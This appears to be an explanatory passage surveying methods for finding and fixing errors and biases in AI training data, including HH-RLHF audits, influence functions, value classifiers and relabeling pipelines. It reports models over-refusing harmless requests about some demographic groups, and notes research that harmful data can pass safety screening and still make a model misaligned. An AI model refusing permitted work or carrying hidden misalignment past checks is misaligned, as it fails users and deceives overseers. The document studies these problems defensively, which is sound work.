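*Confident Learning* (2019) introduced a method for data with a fixed list of labels. A model predicts each item's label after training on other items. The method then sets a threshold for each label, equal to the model's average confidence in that label across the items that carry it. If the threshold for "oppose" is 0.6 and the model gives "oppose" a probability of 0.7 for an answer labeled "support", the method counts that label as a likely error. These counts also estimate how often annotators record one label in place of another, which loss correction requires.

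The method found many mistakes in well-known datasets, including ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. But it can detect a mistake only when the model's prediction differs from the label. If enough writers share Ben's misconception, the model will learn it and the method will miss it. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found that the errors the method identified in CIFAR-10, another set of photographs, did not match those that people recognized.

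Influence estimates apply to a wider range of data. They predict how a model's loss on a trusted set of examples would change if one training example counted slightly more:

influence of example i = −g_trusted · H⁻¹ · gᵢ.

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the example's loss, the direction of parameter change that increases that loss fastest, and g_trusted is the gradient of the loss on the trusted set. H describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive influence means the example makes the model worse on the trusted set.

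In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) made influence functions practical for large reward models by approximating the Hessian and compressing each example's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. They tested the method on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of preference comparisons, after flipping 6.56% of labels to favor longer answers or 4.17% to favor more sycophantic ones. The method detected the flipped labels better than GPT-4o and several outlier detectors.

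The researchers had to build a separate trusted set for each bias. The one for length contained 2,629 comparisons in which the preferred answer was helpful and short. The choice of trusted set therefore determines what counts as a fault. If the set contained only arguments against kidney sales, good arguments for them would appear harmful.

People reviewed 100 comparisons that the method had flagged as suspicious in the original HH-RLHF data and judged 47 of them to be mislabeled. Because the sample included only flagged comparisons, 47% is not an estimate of the error rate in the whole dataset.

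Other tools compare each example with similar ones. In *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026) looked for recordings of a robot performing a task well but paired with an instruction for a different task, such as "open the oven" when the robot closes it. Ordinary quality filters pass these recordings because the movements are fine. A dataset of written demonstrations could have the same fault if a good answer about bone marrow donation were paired with a question about kidneys.

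Their method finds the most similar recordings and checks their instructions. It does this separately for each camera and for the robot's own position data, then combines the results, giving more weight to sources that point clearly to one task. The researchers swapped 30% of the instructions in two real-robot datasets. In one of them, the method proposed the right replacement for 97.9% of the mismatches it caught. But each task had many recordings and a standard instruction, so most of the similar recordings were correctly labeled, whereas moral questions have no such list of correct answers.

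A developer can also have a language model judge each answer. The model can detect some errors, such as invented citations, but it will miss any misconception it shares with the writer. It may also mistake valid disagreement for error, as GPT-4 often did on VariErr.

Researchers can measure how much an error-finding tool misses by planting errors and counting how many it finds. *Evian* (2026), which audits instruction data about images, used a language model to insert realistic errors of perception, fact and logic into examples from a set of 250,000. Real mistakes may be harder to find than planted ones, especially if many people share them.

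### An audit of HH-RLHF

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, combined a search for contradictory neighbors with a judge model to audit the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF. Their method has four steps:

1. Find the 15 comparisons with the most similar prompts.
2. Have a language model estimate the probability of the annotator's recorded choice, first on its own and then after seeing one of these neighbors as an example.
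3. Calculate the change in log-probability, average it over the neighbors, and compare this average with those of the neighbors themselves.
4. Flag the most extreme results in both directions.

At the low extreme, similar examples make the recorded choice look much less likely. Filters that examined each comparison separately missed over 99% of these cases. At the high extreme, the model gave the choice a very low probability to begin with, and any example raised it somewhat.

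The researchers flagged about 8,500 comparisons, or 5.3% of the data. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, then examined each one alongside its most contradictory neighbor. It labeled 32.4% of the flagged comparisons faulty, compared with 14.9% of 1,490 randomly chosen ones.

The random sample also provides an estimate of how much the search missed. If 14.9% of the whole dataset is faulty, it contains about 24,000 faulty comparisons. The search flagged only 2,750 that Gemini judged faulty, or 11% of that total, so cleaning only those would leave most of the faults in place.

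These numbers depend heavily on the judge, since the researchers collected no new human labels. In a smaller audit of HH-RLHF's test data, they had models from Google, Meta and Anthropic judge the same pairs, and all three agreed on 48% of them. Gemini alone confirmed 191 errors, at least two models agreed on 118, and all three agreed on 38. A contradiction between similar comparisons may also reflect two annotators with different values.

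Song and colleagues tried a related search on data closer to demonstrations, 8,433 HelpSteer2 answers with the highest helpfulness rating. They looked for answers that made the model worse at predicting other top-rated answers, then paired them with similar low-rated answers. Using Gemini to check the pairs, they confirmed a contradiction in 18 of 70, compared with 4 of 70 pairs from the rest of the top-rated answers. The faults included invented citations and wrong dates.

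### When a correct comparison is a bad demonstration

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the part of HH-RLHF about avoiding harm. To create this data, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful behavior and then marked the more harmful of two answers. The researchers read about 4,200 of the conversations that crowdworkers had judged less harmful. They classified 11.8% as acceptable, because the model refused or explained the problem, and 44.5% as unhelpful, often because the model had misunderstood or produced nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and had been chosen only because the alternative was worse.

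This is compatible with the much lower error rate that Song and colleagues found. A comparison is correct if the annotator picked the better answer, even if both are terrible, but a demonstration has to be worth imitating. The difference matters because developers often fine-tune a model on the preferred answers before using DPO, as Chehbouni and colleagues did, and that step turns every preferred answer into a demonstration.

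They also found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness data than in the helpfulness data. A model might therefore learn to associate these words with danger. After training on the dataset, models refused harmless requests about some demographic groups more often than others. An audit that checks answers one at a time can't find this kind of fault, which lies in how topics are distributed across the data.

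### Measuring the values in the data

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) classified the values expressed in whole datasets. They derived seven categories from philosophical literature, labeled 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF by hand, and trained a classifier on those labels. People checked 500 of its classifications and found 84% correct.

One of the datasets was a version of Alpaca with 52,002 demonstrations by GPT-4. The classifier assigned 66.56% of them to "wisdom and knowledge", 26.45% to "information seeking", and only 0.17%, or about 88 examples, to "justice and human and animal rights". Obi and colleagues conclude that the data underrepresents social and civic values.

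The method seems to measure a conversation's topic more than the values the answer supports. For example, the researchers illustrate the justice category with a user who asks how to buy a slave and an assistant that replies, "Are you sure you want to do that?" In HH-RLHF, justice accounted for 1.76% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. The low figure for Alpaca therefore suggests that the model saw few demonstrations about rights, but it doesn't show which positions those demonstrations took. With so few examples, classification errors could also change the figure considerably.

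Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured political positions more directly in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They sampled the training data of OLMo 3, an open model, and had two other language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
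| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

The fine-tuning data had less political content than the pretraining data but leaned more strongly to the left. Nearly all of the fine-tuning data was neutral, so if the classifier mislabeled even 1% of neutral documents as left-leaning, those errors would make up over 40% of the documents counted as left-leaning.

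The researchers also compared the training data with the models' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, and found a correlation of 0.88. Most of the models already showed the same leanings before fine-tuning, so the correlation does not establish that the demonstrations caused them. The fine-tuning experiments by Bhatia and colleagues provide better evidence of causation.

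### Finding what a model learned by accident

A dataset can teach preferences that its creators never intended, such as a taste for eloquent answers. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, looked for these in a reward model that had been trained on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo first marked whether each text had any of 19 features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were intended, and the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were not. The researchers then fitted the equation

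r(t) = α + Σₖ βₖ · fₖ(t) + error,

where r(t) is the reward for text t, fₖ(t) is 1 if the text has feature k and 0 otherwise, and α is a constant for each prompt. The coefficient βₖ, which they call the feature's imprint, estimates how much the feature adds to the reward when the others stay the same.

An earlier version of the reward model, from before training on HH-RLHF, had an imprint of −0.85 for harmlessness and 1.40 for eloquence. After training, these became 2.09 and 0.81. Training therefore instilled the intended preference for harmlessness and weakened, but did not remove, an unintended preference for eloquence. An auditor who saw only the trained model might have blamed HH-RLHF for the preference for eloquence, which the model already had.

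In 26% of comparisons, the trained reward model still gave the higher score to the answer that people had rejected. GPT-4 Turbo's choice matched the human choice in 86% of cases where both versions of the reward model also matched it, but in only 34% of cases where neither did. Some of the human labels were probably wrong, though GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model could also share a bias.

A developer could adapt this method to demonstrations by replacing the reward with the change in an answer's log-probability during fine-tuning. If log-probability rose more for eloquent answers than for plain ones with the same content, the model would have learned to favor eloquence.

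### Removing and rewriting faulty answers

The simplest way to clean data is to delete whatever looks wrong, but this can delete minority views too. Suppose 1,000 answers consist of 100 with errors, 100 that express a sincere minority view, and 800 that express the majority view. A filter flags 60% of the errors, 50% of the minority answers, and 5% of the majority answers. Deleting everything it flags reduces the error rate from 10% to 4.7%, but it also reduces the minority's share of the valid answers from 11.1% to 6.2%.

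Song and colleagues tried to protect unusual data by never deleting a comparison that was among the 15 nearest neighbors of at most one other comparison. This rule protects rare questions but not rare answers to common questions. If a dataset contains many questions about organ sales and most answers oppose them, a thoughtful answer in favor would have many neighbors that contradict it, and the rule would not prevent its deletion.

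Rewriting poor labels keeps more of the data than deleting the demonstrations. *MolmoAct2* (2026), a paper on a robot-control model, found crowdsourced demonstrations with labels such as "Test run" and used a vision-language model to write new instructions from video frames. This roughly doubled the number of distinct instructions, from 71,121 to 146,485. More varied instructions are not necessarily more accurate, and a wrong new label can do more harm than a meaningless old one. Holk and colleagues also describe a trade-off between filtering and relabeling.

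For written answers, Luo, Luo and colleagues combined several kinds of cleaning in *RobustFT* (2024):

1. The model answers each prompt directly, and again after several rounds of reasoning and reflection.
2. A checker compares these two answers with the demonstration and marks the demonstration as doubtful if they are inconsistent.
3. The model answers each doubtful prompt once more, with similar trusted demonstrations in view.
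4. A reviewing model combines this answer with the one from the reasoning process to produce a replacement.
5. By default, the method keeps the half of the replacements in which the model was most confident and discards the rest.

The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, in percent, on a general knowledge test after the researchers added wrong answers to its training data.

| Method | 30% wrong | 50% wrong | 70% wrong |
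|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 65.3 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.5 | 47.5 | 37.3 |
| Model selects its own data | 59.1 | 53.4 | 44.0 |
| RobustFT | 68.2 | 68.0 | 67.6 |

RobustFT lost very little accuracy as the noise increased, and did better than no fine-tuning on all five tests in the study. Luo and colleagues conclude that a model can't identify noise by itself, because they found that letting it select its own data did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Their results only partly support this, since self-selection did better than ordinary fine-tuning in 9 of the 15 combinations of test and noise level.

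The method depends on the model already knowing a lot about the subject. It treats a demonstration as doubtful when it conflicts with the model's own answers, so it could replace a surgeon's unfamiliar but correct answer with the model's mistake. On a contested question, it could replace differing views with the model's own. Iterative label refinement, described earlier, has a similar risk when its annotator prefers one side.

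*Automated Data Curation for Robust Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) recommends a more cautious approach. Its method deletes an answer only when confident that the answer is bad, and replaces one only when confident that the replacement is better. This should prevent some unnecessary changes, but it offers little protection against a judge that is confident and biased.

For questions that involve values, a developer could show Ben the evidence about kidney donors and ask him to revise his own answer, instead of having a model rewrite it. The developer could then compare the distribution of stances before and after cleaning to see whether the cleaning changed more than the factual claims.

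Screening also has limits that no threshold will fix. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that harmful training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Retraining and comparing

Cleaner data does not always produce a noticeably better model. Song and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO on four versions of HH-RLHF. They measured accuracy as how often the model ranked the two answers in a test comparison the same way the human annotator had.

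| Training data | Accuracy on the original test data |
|---|---|
| Uncleaned | 68.45% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 68.76% |
| All flagged comparisons deleted, without a judge | 68.79% |
| Reversed labels corrected, other confirmed errors deleted | 68.96% |

The largest gain was about half a percentage point, and each result came from a single full training run. The researchers corrected 142 test comparisons whose labels Gemini had judged to be reversed, and on these the best version gained 3.5 points, or five comparisons. When they repeated the last part of training with five random seeds, every model trained on corrected labels did better on these comparisons than every model trained on uncleaned labels. This improvement is therefore probably real, at least by Gemini's standard.

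Deleting all the flagged comparisons worked almost as well as having Gemini check them first, but it removed 4,969 that Gemini had rated as sound. Deleting the same number at random would have shown how much of the gain came from removing the right examples.

To learn how cleaning affects a model's values, a developer would need to test more than accuracy. The developer should ask the original and retrained models the same value-laden questions, repeating each question several times with the same decoding settings. The developer could also check internal warning signs such as the toxic persona feature. Training each version several times would help separate the effect of cleaning from chance.
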